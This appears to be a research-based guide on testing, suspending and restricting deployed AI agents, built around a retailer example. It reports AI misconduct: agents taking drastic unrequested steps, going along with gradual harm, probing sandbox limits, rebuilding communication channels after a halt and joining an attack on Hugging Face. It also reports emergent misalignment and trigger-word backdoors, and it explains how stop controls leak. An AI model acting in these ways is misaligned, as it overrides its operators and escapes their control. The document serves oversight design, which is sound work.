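Making the tests more realistic changed which failures appeared. In the cruder tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing and could not reach a human. The realistic tests never created that situation, and its score for worrying behaviour fell. Sonnet 4.6 refused blatantly harmful requests in the cruder tests, but in the realistic ones it went along with harm that was part of routine work or built up gradually, and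 its score rose. Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that the realistic tests drifted further from what the researchers had set out to examine.

The retailer would learn little about the agent from a test customer who openly asks for help with refund fraud, and more from one who makes three plausible complaints over two months.

### Empty and full environments

Many synthetic environments are sparse because inventing a whole company's records takes a lot of work. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) measured how much this sparseness affects results. It compared 2,400 runs of ten models in four synthetic public-service workplaces with 1,000 runs of the same models in a nearly empty sandbox. The workplaces, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing, contained budgets, procedures and schedules. Most of the workplace runs used vague instructions such as "Do what you want."

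Some behaviour carried over between the full workplaces and the empty sandbox. Given vague instructions, agents produced a document or set themselves a task in 18.7% of runs in the workplaces and 16.0% in the sandbox. The models also ranked similarly on this measure in both environments, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

The ranking of models by whether they read the records before acting had a correlation of only 0.19. This is not very surprising, because the sandbox had only two files on which to base the measure, but it illustrates the problem with a sparse test. The retailer can't find out whether an agent reads the refund policy before paying if the environment contains no refund policy.

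Agents also tested the limits of their environment 60% less often in the full workplaces, averaging 0.34 turns per run compared with 0.87. In most of these turns, the agent only reasoned about blocked software. An empty sandbox can therefore make agents look more troublesome than they would be if they had work to do.

Most of the ten models were small or old by late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. Kozachek and Srivastava also compared one artificial environment with another. Only the agent's edits changed their full workplaces, which made it easy to tell what the agent had caused but left out the new messages and moving deadlines of a live office.

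### Which findings carry over to live use?

Anthropic suggests judging how much a bad simulated run should count by whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model behaves in a simulation as it would outside one. Suppose the retailer's agent deletes the wrong one of two duplicate accounts in a valid simulation. Because the live database also has duplicate accounts, the retailer has learned about a real danger from a single run. It hasn't learned how often the mistake would happen, since even Williams and colleagues' careful forecasts were sometimes far off.

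A clean record is weaker evidence, partly for statistical reasons. If an agent fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Opus 5.5 completed 300 runs without an attack, but an agent that fails once in every hundred runs would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. The real uncertainty is greater because the runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, so they weren't fully independent. The calculation also covers only situations like those in the test, and assumes that the agent would behave the same way if it believed the situation was real. More runs would reduce the statistical uncertainty but wouldn't address either of these limits.

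Clean results are more convincing when they concern the software around the agent. Whether the enforcement point refuses a £900 refund doesn't depend on what the agent believes about its surroundings, so the retailer can test that thoroughly in a synthetic environment, as long as the live system uses the same software and settings. The exception is that some faults appear only under live timing, as in *Governed Capability Evolution*.

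## What does suspending an agent stop, and what does it leave running?

Suspension withdraws all of an agent's permission to act while the organisation decides whether to restore, restrict or retire the agent. If the retailer stops its agent because it is refunding the wrong customers, the stop command may halt only the running program. Refunds already in a queue, scheduled jobs and helper agents may carry on.

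### Five ways to stop an agent

| Action | What it stops | How quickly | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | The agent's next steps | Often only after the current step | Tool calls in progress, and other runs |
| Block all tool calls | Every new action that passes the enforcement point | At the next call, once the block arrives | Calls already let through, and routes around the enforcement point |
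| Revoke credentials | New requests that use those credentials | When each system next checks them | Accepted work, and credentials that the agent passed on |
| Roll back to an earlier version | The newer version's behaviour | Once the old version has replaced the new one | Faults that both versions share, and saved memory |
| Retire the agent | All future use | Slowly, since somebody must close every account and job | Anything that the closing-down missed |

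Blocking all tool calls comes closest to suspension as a use state. The retailer should probably do that first, because it is quick and easy to reverse, and then revoke the credentials in case some action bypasses the enforcement point. Rolling back and retiring are decisions for after an investigation.

Some systems also "quarantine" an agent, but this may not stop it from acting. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to report the state of many agents. An operator can mark an agent as quarantined while it is still running, so that other agents can avoid it. The operator's mark overrides the agent's own report, which is sensible because a faulty agent may report that it is healthy. But the mark only describes the agent, so something else has to block its actions.

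### Do stop commands work?

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the stop controls in six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five of them can pause for approval before an action. In all five, the pause held that action but let another action in the same step go ahead. For example, the retailer's agent might ask an employee to approve a £180 refund and, in the same step, email the customer that the money is on its way. The email would be sent while the refund was still awaiting approval.

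In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, LangGraph, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, and none of the 694 actions due later did. Khan then had four language models attempt three tasks chosen to provoke the problem, and an action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the models usually made changes one at a time on customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark.

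Cancelling was also unreliable, because in every framework at least one kind of action could still take effect after the software had reported the run cancelled. Resuming a paused run caused a different problem in the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, which restarted the interrupted step from its beginning. If the agent had issued a refund earlier in that step, the customer would receive it twice. Three other frameworks avoided this by keeping a record of finished work.

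Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures. Six were about repeated work after a resume, five about several approval requests pending at once, and two about cancellation. When Khan sent every action through a separate gate outside the framework, none of the 1,200 runs leaked an action. The gate is Khan's own product and works only if no action can bypass it, but the result is good evidence for putting the enforcement point outside the agent's software.

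*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the official documentation for these tools and found that it often states their limits plainly. Under A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, a system attempts cancellation "but success is not guaranteed". Under MCP, the program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The CrewAI framework had no stop command.

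### What survives a suspension

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example that fits the retailer well. Before the suspension, the agent queues a refund and reserves the money with the payment provider. The retailer then cancels the task, revokes the agent's access key and confirms that its program has exited. All three steps succeed, but a separate worker program with its own key still takes the refund from the queue and pays it.

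Zhu and Wang's remedy is a "fence", a rule that makes the receiving system refuse any action that depends on the withdrawn authority. They tested this in software, without real outside services. A scheduled action still took effect in two runs where they only cancelled the task, and in one where they withdrew the authority centrally but installed no fence. With a fence, the receiving system refused the action.

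The retailer would have to look for at least five kinds of leftovers:

- **Queued actions**, such as refunds that the agent requested before the suspension.
- **Scheduled jobs**, such as a nightly task that the agent created and that runs under the scheduler's account.
- **Delegated work**, which helper agents or outside services may continue with their own credentials.
- **Saved memory**, such as a false note that a customer is entitled to refunds, which the agent will read again after it restarts.
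- **Effects elsewhere**, such as emails and payments, which the retailer can only correct or try to reverse.

Emptying the queue isn't enough, because many harmful requests may not have been issued yet. Zhan and colleagues showed this with a smart-home assistant that had read a corrupted schedule. When the alert came 15 seconds after it began serving users, the assistant had typically sent seven wrong commands to a lamp. Another 13 were still preventable, with the first due 7.6 seconds later. Of 76 such preventable actions in total, the system had issued only one when the alert came, and the other 75 would come from work that hadn't started.

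Stopping the source of the bad schedule prevented none of the 13 commands, because the assistant had already read the schedule by then. Stopping the assistant's whole team prevented all of them but left users without answers. Zhan and colleagues' system, Airlock, records which agent has read what and stops only the affected work. It blocked every wrong lamp command while an unrelated automation agent kept working. But none of the controls the researchers tested restored the assistant's correct answers after the late alert, because the corrupted schedule was still in its memory.

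Halting agents can achieve little if their environment stays the same, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. According to Zhan and colleagues, agents in OpenAI's internal cyber security tests were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they used shared credentials to turn a software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

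The halt stopped particular agents, but their replacements could evidently still reach shared infrastructure and find each other. These agents were part of experiments, and detailed public accounts of a business suspending an agent that serves customers are much harder to find.

### The order approved under version 41

An enforcement point can catch a queued action if it can tell that the approval is out of date. Shajari's system for adjusting an agent's authority does this with version numbers. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent:

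1. The agent proposes an order that is within its limits. The system approves it and labels it with the current authority version, 41.
2. The order waits in a queue.
3. New evidence reduces the agent's trading limit. Nobody has edited the written policy, but the policy now justifies less authority, so the version becomes 42.
4. A worker program takes the order from the queue and presents it for execution.
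5. The enforcement point compares the two numbers and rejects the order, which needs a completely new approval under version 42.

If v is the version on the order and V(t) is the current version when the order is about to take effect, the rule is:

reject the order if v ≠ V(t)

The time t matters because a check at step 1 would pass, and so would any later check that only confirmed that somebody had approved the order. Even a check just before the order goes to the broker leaves a short gap in which the authority could change. To close that gap, either the broker would have to check the version as part of accepting the order, or the version and the order would have to be in one database that updates them together. Once an outside broker has irrevocably accepted an order, a new version number can't stop it.

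Shajari tested a simpler case than the example. The test approved an action under version 1, changed the authority to version 2, and presented the old approval directly to a local gateway. The gateway rejected it without calling the simulated broker. The test didn't use a queue or a real broker, so it shows the comparison works in this software, but not that it would stop a delayed order in a real market.

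A suspension could use the same rule by removing all the agent's authority and raising the version number. The retailer's payment provider is unlikely to check the retailer's version numbers, so the best practical place for the check is the retailer's last gateway before the provider.

The version numbers also help when a suspension ends. In another of Shajari's tests, unusual market conditions cut the agent's maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and removed its permission to trade live. When normal conditions returned, the agent regained its authority, but under version 3 instead of version 1. An order approved under version 1 would still fail, so lifting a suspension wouldn't release a backlog of old orders.

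Because a single version number covers all of the agent's authority, every waiting account deletion needs new approval even if the retailer changes only the refund limit. The number also fails to change when an employee withdraws approval for one refund without changing the agent's general limits. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases but hasn't built it into the prototype.

### What stopping costs, and what a fallback must provide

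Suppose the agent is exchanging a customer's broken lamp, and is suspended after asking a courier to collect the old one but before ordering the replacement. The customer could end up with no lamp and no refund. Somebody needs to compile a list of unfinished cases and the steps the agent completed in each, using the courier's and payment provider's records as well as the agent's own log.

Staffing is harder to fix at short notice. The customer-support agent described earlier handled 45% of sessions alone. If it were suspended, people would have to handle all 100 of every hundred sessions instead of 55, or about 82% more. The extra work might be smaller, since the agent probably handled the easier cases. But the operators could be out of practice at those cases, and the company may have reduced its staff.

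Other systems may depend on the agent too. In the smart-home test, blocking all device commands stopped the faulty assistant but also stopped the automation agent, which had never read the bad schedule. Zhan and colleagues found the same trade-off in the built-in controls of A2A and LangGraph. These controls either contained at most a third of the faults or kept at most 16% of the unaffected work without redoing it.

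But selective stopping needs good records. When Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents on an overloaded version of Airlock, its records arrived tens of seconds late, and only one of 22 runs avoided harmful actions after the alert. If the retailer doesn't know how far a fault has spread, it should stop everything, despite the disruption, and then release the work it can show is unaffected.

A fallback therefore needs people or simpler software to do the urgent work, access to the necessary systems, and a safe way to leave each task unfinished. The retailer might decide that an interrupted exchange always goes to an employee within an hour, while an interrupted reply to a complaint can wait until the next day. It should also practise a suspension on a quiet day to check whether employees still have the logins and knowledge to issue refunds themselves.

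### What happened when California suspended driverless cars

Driverless cars show that a sudden stop can be dangerous. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the crash of a Pony.ai test car in October 2021. The driving software treated a harmless rounding difference as a location error and shut itself down. Within 2.5 seconds, the car hit a street sign. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road.

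California's rules now require manufacturers to explain how a car reaches a "minimal risk condition" when its driving system fails, and how it comes to a controlled stop if it can't reach one. Manufacturers must also report cars stuck in traffic lanes, including how long each was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The retailer could keep similar records of what each suspension interrupted.

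California's experience with the robotaxi company Cruise shows the problem with having only an all-or-nothing response. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke the company's permits, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and its robotaxi service closed.

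The DMV has since gained the intermediate powers it lacked. Regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026 let it limit a manufacturer's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It can also restrict operating hours or require a person in the car. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others start later. A separate regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, keeps its own requirements for robotaxis, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

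These powers would have let the DMV order the smaller fleet in August 2023 instead of negotiating it. Nobody can know whether a stricter limit would have prevented the October crash, since half the fleet was still on the road. The precedent supports having options besides suspension, but it doesn't show that the milder ones are safe enough.

The new rules also let local officials close an area to driverless cars during an emergency. No more cars may enter, and manufacturers must direct those already inside to leave within two minutes. The retailer could similarly stop giving its agent new cases and allow it a short time to finish the current ones. If the retailer suspects that somebody has manipulated the agent, it shouldn't allow this extra time, because the agent could issue many refunds in two minutes.

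### What should reinstatement require?

California has tied reinstatement to the reason for the suspension. As of January 2025, the California Code of Regulations' *Reinstatement of Testing Permit* required a manufacturer to stop all testing on public roads until the DMV verified that it had corrected the deficiencies. To get one of the newer, partial restrictions lifted, a manufacturer submits data on how it has addressed the problem. After Pony.ai corrected its faulty code, the DMV restored its permit in 2022 but required a safety driver.

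The retailer should first confirm that the AI agent's suspension is complete. Zhu and Wang's system reports that the old authority will have no further effects, that some are still to come, or that the status is unknown. It never treats a timeout as success. If an outside service offers no way to query, block or confirm its pending work, and the permission never expires, the status stays unknown, and the retailer should plan for a late refund.

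The retailer then needs evidence about the cause. It could recreate the failure in a synthetic environment, confirm that the old version still fails there, and check that the repaired version doesn't. If it can't recreate the failure, a clean run of the repaired version is only weak evidence that the repair worked. The retailer should also remove false notes from the agent's memory and compare unfinished cases with the payment provider's records, so that the restarted agent doesn't repeat a refund. The Cruise case is a good reason to take this evidence from records that neither the agent nor its supplier can edit.

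Sometimes the agent has no fault to repair, as when market conditions alone reduced the authority of Shajari's trading agent. If the retailer suspends its agent because the courier's tracking system is unreliable, evidence that the tracking works again may be enough to lift the suspension. After a fault in the agent itself, Pony.ai's return with a safety driver is a better model, and the agent should resume issuing refunds with an employee approving each one.

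## How can one behaviour be restricted while the rest of the agent stays in use?

If a retailer's agent starts writing poor replies to complaints, customers should still be able to ask it where their parcels are. The retailer can stop the agent from answering complaints and keep it answering parcel questions if it can tell the two kinds of work apart. To do this, it divides the agent's work into behavioural units and gives each its own use state. These limits work only to the extent that the units are separate.

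### Five ways to draw a unit

A good unit to restrict is one that the enforcement point can recognise before an action takes effect, that the retailer can test separately, and that something outside the agent can block.

| Unit | Example | Recognisable before the action? | Testable separately? | Blockable from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The refund tool | Yes, from its name in the tool call | Yes, though one tool may do many things | Yes |
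| Class of action | Anything that deletes data | Only if somebody has classified every tool correctly | Yes, but the tests must cover several tools | Yes, on the same condition |
| Installable skill | A package of instructions for handling damaged goods | Yes, when the agent loads it | Partly | Its loading, yes; its effects, only through the tools it uses |
| Task type | Complaints | Often not, since one message can raise several matters | Yes, with sample cases | Only if something other than the agent decides the type |
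| Range of cases | UK orders under £50 | Yes, if the range depends on recorded facts | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |

Tools are the easiest units to restrict, but they can be too coarse. The same refund tool pays out £5 and £5,000, and a coding agent's shell can do almost anything. Classes of action are closer to what the retailer cares about, because a deletion is equally bad whichever tool performs it. But restricting a class depends on labelling actions correctly, and Yan's experiment suggests that a language model shouldn't be the only source of the labels.

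When restricting a whole tool would be too broad, the restriction can apply only to certain cases. For example, the "watch mode" in some of OpenAI's products applies only on sensitive sites, where the agent also stops taking its regular screenshots. Feng and colleagues point out that the software must not miss a sensitive site, but that triggering the mode too often interrupts the user's work. A range such as "orders under £50" is easier for the retailer to apply, because it can look up the value of an order, whereas software has to judge whether a web page is sensitive.

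Limits based on task type match how a manager thinks about the work, but they are hard to enforce. A case can change type partway through, as when a customer asks about a parcel and then makes a complaint. If the agent decides the type of each case, a manipulated agent can choose the type with the loosest limits.

### Can a skill be tested by itself?

An installable skill is a package that an agent loads when a task requires it. In *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) define a skill by six parts: when it applies, its instructions, its constraints, the tools it uses, its procedure and its intended effects. They conclude that an organisation can check a tool's specification or a fixed workflow before use, but a skill only in part. A skill's instructions are in ordinary language, and their effect depends on how the model interprets them.

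Badhe and colleagues also give a rule for when a skill may run. If T is the set of tools that the skill declares and P is the set that the agent may currently use, the skill may run only if:

T ⊆ P

Suppose a skill for damaged goods declares the order lookup, the refund tool and the messaging tool. If the retailer suspends refunds, the whole skill stops, including the part that only looks up orders. Stopping the skill this way also relies on the declaration being complete, so the enforcement point still has to check each call the agent makes. Somebody has to write the permitted set carefully, too. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark on which coding agents often omitted permissions that a task needed and included others that it didn't.

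Separate tests of a skill can also miss its most important rules. In *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*, Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) give the example of a skill that streams video from a living-room camera only if the affected residents consent. The residents consent in every ordinary test, so deleting the consent rule doesn't change the results.

Zhan, Ma and Haddadi measured this with 12 skills and four language models. First, they deleted every instruction whose removal didn't harm performance on authorised tasks, which removed over 94% of the text. They then made matched pairs of requests that differed in a single fact, such as whether a resident had consented. Each model received 108 requests that it should not have carried out, or 432 in all. The results depended heavily on where the rule was:

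| Where the rule was | Forbidden actions that took effect, out of 432 |
|---|---|
| In the original skill | 38 |
| Nowhere, after the deletions | 265 |
| In a short prompt | 29 |
| In a check outside the model | 0 |

Zhan, Ma and Haddadi ran these tests in a simulated environment, with one small trial on a real camera. With the outside check in place, one of the four models completed too few of the authorised tasks. The comparison is still good evidence that the retailer should test its refund skill with pairs of requests, such as the same £40 refund requested once by the account holder and once by a stranger, and should put the rule about account holders in the enforcement point.

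### A full assignment for the retailer's agent

The retailer might give its agent four units:

| Unit | Use state | What the enforcement point checks | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order answers | Conditional use | The order belongs to the customer in the conversation | Sends the answer |
| Refunds | Conditional use | The amount is at most £500 | Holds the refund until an employee approves it |
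| Complaint replies | Shadow mode | The agent is sending free text | Logs the draft and sends nothing |
| Account deletion | Suspended | The agent is using the deletion tool | Refuses and alerts an employee |

Order answers and complaint replies are both messages to customers, so they would be hard to tell apart if the agent sent both through a single messaging tool. The retailer can instead provide two tools, one that fills a fixed template with a parcel's status from the order database and one that sends free text. Building tools that match the units is generally easier than having software infer which unit a call belongs to.

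Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, asks where a second parcel is, and wants to close the account. The message involves all four units:

1. The agent looks up both orders. The enforcement point confirms that they belong to this customer and allows the lookups.
2. The agent sends the second parcel's status through the template, and the customer receives it immediately.
3. The agent requests a £40 refund for the lamp. The enforcement point holds the request for an employee.
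4. The agent writes an apology. The enforcement point logs it, and an employee writes the real reply without seeing it.
5. The agent requests the deletion. The enforcement point refuses, and an employee deals with the account.

The enforcement point bases each decision on the tool call and the retailer's own records. It never relies on the agent's description of what it is doing, because a manipulated agent could describe a deletion as an answer to a question about an order.

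The retailer also needs rules for calls that don't belong to exactly one unit. The enforcement point should refuse a call that belongs to no unit and apply the limits of every relevant unit to a call that belongs to several. Applying all the limits means the retailer doesn't have to decide which unit's state is stricter, which may be impossible because not every pair of use states can be ranked.

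Dividing the work this way makes the shadow log slightly less reliable, because an employee who approves the £40 refund knows what the agent proposed, so their reply to the complaint isn't fully independent of the agent. The retailer could have a different employee write the reply.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing all such limits in one specification for the whole application, called a behavioural envelope. One component checks the interactions between agents, tools and data. Another controls whether the application may change its own structure, for example by adding an agent. The second check would help the retailer, because suspending deletion achieves little if the agent can start a helper with its own deletion tool. The paper's prototype demonstrates some of these mechanisms, but it provides no evidence of how much harm they prevent.

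### The Digital Apprentice

An assignment like this one changes as evidence arrives, so the retailer needs rules for promoting and demoting each unit. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, June 2026) sets out such rules. Its system keeps a separate tier for each skill, where a skill is a kind of work that the agent learns from a particular professional.

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
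|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe only | Watch people work and form hypotheses | Goes through the agent's inferences with it |
| L0, sandbox | Produce isolated drafts for one authorised skill | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Produce output that is ready to be carried out | Approves each output before it has any outside effect |
| L2, autonomous | Carry out the skill under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

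To enter L0, a skill needs only an observation period and a person's authorisation. For the later promotions, the system divides the agent's outputs into windows of equal size. The correction rate ρ of a window is the share of its outputs that a person had to correct. The system promotes a skill after window t only if all of these conditions hold:

- **Improvement:** the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier, so ρ(t) < ρ(t − 3).
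- **Few remaining corrections:** ρ(t) is at or below a fixed limit.
- **Quality:** if a validated quality score is available, a large enough share of the outputs reaches an acceptable score.
- **Authorisation:** a person explicitly approves the promotion.

Suppose the agent drafts refund decisions in windows of 100, and employees correct 12, 9, 7 and 4 of them in successive windows. If the limit is 5%, the fourth window meets the first two conditions, since 4% is below both 12% and 5%. If there is a quality score, the drafts must pass that too. A manager must then authorise the promotion, because the agent cannot promote itself.

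The system demotes a skill automatically, without authorisation, if its correction rate rises above a second limit or if the agent's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs gets too high. To be promoted again, the skill has to meet every condition again and get a new authorisation. Making demotion easier than promotion is sensible because a mistaken promotion can cost customers money, while a needless demotion mostly wastes employees' time.

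Under the improvement condition, an agent that never needs a correction can never be promoted, because its correction rate is already 0% and can't fall, while an agent whose rate falls from 12% to 4% can be. The retailer could fix this by dropping the condition for skills whose correction rate has stayed below the limit for several windows.

Weber and Taneja acknowledge a more serious weakness in that the correction rate also falls when reviewers stop paying attention. They recommend monitoring reviewers and occasionally inserting known errors to see if the reviewers notice. Corrections also fall at L2 because people check only exceptions, so the trigger for demotion becomes less sensitive just as the agent becomes more independent. Employees should therefore continue to review a random sample at L2.

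The tiers also leave a large gap between L1, where a person approves everything, and L2, where nobody approves anything in advance. The retailer would probably want a tier between them, such as one that allows automatic refunds up to £50.

The pilot tested the quality of the agent's output, but not the tiers, the promotion rule or automatic demotion. In each part of the pilot, one language model answered 40 to 60 prompts and another scored the answers on six qualities, such as whether they gave a clear next step. The average score was 0.717 when the model only retrieved passages from a professional's material, and 0.957 after Weber and Taneja had turned that material into structured guidance. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the score fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers restored it to 0.957. The pilot reports no confidence intervals. It provides some evidence that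 a system can detect a drop in quality and respond, but giving a skill more independence based on its performance remains a proposal.

### When permitted steps combine harmfully

All of this assumes the retailer can judge each unit separately. But if one unit is allowed to read customer records and another is allowed to send email, the agent can send a customer's address to a stranger without breaking either unit's limits.

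Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that ordinary access control can't catch this, because it ignores what the agent did earlier. It asks only whether this agent may use this tool. Their alternative is a rule over sequences, which takes four inputs:

- the agent's identity and registered purpose
- every step it has taken so far
- the action it proposes to take next
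- facts shared across all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read confidential data

A rule returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent's next action would violate it. Many rules need only the values 0 and 1. For example, a rule can return 1 if the action would send something outside the company and no approval appears among the agent's earlier steps.

The enforcement point can keep a few running values instead of rereading the whole history, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read, whether anybody has given approval, and how many steps the agent has taken. Facts shared between agents matter when a harmful combination of actions involves two of them. For example, if the retailer's agent reads a record and passes the contents to a helper, the helper's history contains no database read.

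Kaptein and colleagues combine the results of several rules with this formula, where π₁ to πₙ are the individual probabilities:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Suppose the agent has read data with a sensitivity of 4 on a scale up to 5 and now wants to send an email outside the company. The rule against leaks returns 4/5, or 0.8. If a second rule returns 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The organisation chooses the score at which to block the action or ask a person.

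These numbers look more precise than they are. A sensitivity of 4 out of 5 is a label somebody chose, and it doesn't mean 80% of such emails are leaks. The formula also treats violations as independent, so it counts a problem twice when two rules detect it. For a small set of clear dangers, the retailer would do better with rules that allow, hold or refuse.

Even a simple rule needs care. "Send no email after reading a customer record" would stop nearly every order answer, because the agent has to read the order before it can answer. More useful rules for the retailer would be:

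- After reading a customer's record, the agent may send messages only to that customer.
- After opening an outside web page, the agent needs an employee's approval for any refund in the same case, because the page may contain a prompt injection.
- After changing a customer's payment details, the agent may not refund that customer for 24 hours without approval.

Kaptein and colleagues present a conceptual framework with no experiments. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built is better evidence that such rules can work, but it missed about a tenth of the violations, so there is good reason to keep the limits on individual units as well.

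Kaptein and colleagues warn that a constraint may also push an agent towards a route nobody anticipated. If the retailer suspends account deletion but lets the agent edit contact details, the agent could replace a customer's email address and lock the customer out, which is nearly as bad as deleting the account. Whenever the retailer restricts a unit, it should check which other tools can produce a similar result.

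### How many combinations are there?

Each of the four units can be in any of the five restricted use states or be unrestricted, which makes six possibilities per unit. The number of combinations for the whole agent is:

6⁴ = 1,296

The true number is larger, since conditional use with a £50 cap differs from conditional use with a £500 cap. Nobody could test every combination thoroughly, but the retailer uses only one at a time. Changing the state of one unit can lead to only 20 other combinations, because each of the four units has five other states. The retailer can test its current combination and the few changes it plans to make next.

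Many combinations also need little attention, because a suspended unit can't contribute to a leak. The retailer can concentrate on units that read live data or act on live systems. These include units in shadow mode, which read real records.

A system that promotes and demotes skills automatically makes this harder. Under the Digital Apprentice's rules, each skill is promoted or demoted on its own record, and the promotion conditions don't include what the other skills are currently allowed to do. If an agent earns permission to search all customer records and later to write to outside addresses, each promotion can be justified even though the combination is unsafe. The person who authorises the second promotion should see what every skill is currently allowed to do.

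### When one change reaches every unit

Units that look separate to the retailer may share a language model, a prompt, a memory or a database. An employee might add a line to a shared prompt telling the agent to be more generous to unhappy customers. The line is meant for complaint replies, but it could also make the agent propose larger refunds.

Quessada-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, describes a way to trace such effects. The system treats every version of a prompt, model, tool, agent and workflow as a separate item and records which items depend on which. Each type of dependency has one of four settings:

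| Setting | What happens to the dependent item |
|---|---|
| Blocking | The system marks it as affected and may bar it from use until somebody reassesses it |
| Warning | The system marks it as needing attention, but this doesn't decide whether it may be used |
| Informational | The record keeps the link, but the system doesn't pass on the effect |
| None | The system passes on nothing |

When someone edits a prompt, the system marks the prompt, then the agent that uses it, then the workflow that uses the agent. It continues until a pass changes no marks. The process always ends, even if the dependencies form a loop, because the number of items is finite and their marks can only become more serious.

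A mark means that somebody should reassess the item, which is not necessarily faulty. The organisation writes its own rules for what a marked item may do in the meantime. After a model update, for instance, the retailer could let the agent keep answering questions about orders while it moves refunds into shadow mode and retests them.

In Quessada-Vial's tests on a configuration of 11 items, a model update affected five items and smaller changes affected two. In a separate configuration of 13 items, a change affected nine. Checking only the items directly connected to the change found six of the nine, and following the links from those items to their end found all nine. The other three depended on the change indirectly, so a busy employee would overlook them too.

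These were small, constructed examples, and the tests measured what the recorded links connect, not whether anything behaved differently. A dependency map's accuracy also depends on the accuracy and completeness of its links. In one of the three agent frameworks tested, software couldn't read all the connections from the program, so part of the map relied on extra information from developers.

The four settings would also be too coarse for the retailer. All dependencies of one type share a setting, so a prompt edit can't block refunds while only raising a warning about answers about orders. The retailer would have to define separate dependency types for risky and routine work.

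Giving each unit its own prompt limits how many units a prompt edit can affect, but a model update can still affect every unit that uses that model. Separate models would reduce this risk, although they cost more to run and test, and models from one supplier may share faults.

### Does a fault in one behaviour signal others?

If the agent is caught inventing facts in complaint replies, the retailer has to decide whether to trust its answers about orders. Research on language models gives reasons for concern, but the evidence is mixed.

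*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o received extra training on 6,000 coding tasks where every answer contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful or disturbing answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model never did so. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

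Training on secure code had no similar effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers. They also found that the misbehaviour was stronger when a question resembled the training material, and that a model could be trained to misbehave only when a particular word appeared. Such a model could pass all its tests if none contained that word.

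Later work shows that the spread is uneven. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight models on 13 sets of bad examples, which produced 104 altered models, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in each. If r is the rate of a misbehaviour before training and r′ is the rate afterwards, they measured the change as:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A value of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, so a rise from 50% to 70% gives 0.4. The average over all behaviours and training sets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for another model. The training method left much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture untouched, so its near-zero result may not mean that it is especially robust. Another recent model, Gemma-4-31B, had a low average of 0.079 but a change of 0.425 in deception.

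Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of altered models with identical scores on the standard test for emergent misalignment. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. So even if the retailer knows that its agent's model has a general problem, it has to test each unit to find out which ones are affected.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Apparent quick repairs largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. A retailer whose supplier says it has retrained a faulty model should therefore repeat its own tests before trusting the repair.

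*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, including honesty under pressure and protection of privacy. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, and a single common factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation. The average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54. At that correlation, scores on one behaviour explain about 29% of the variation in scores on another, which makes them a useful but far from decisive guide.

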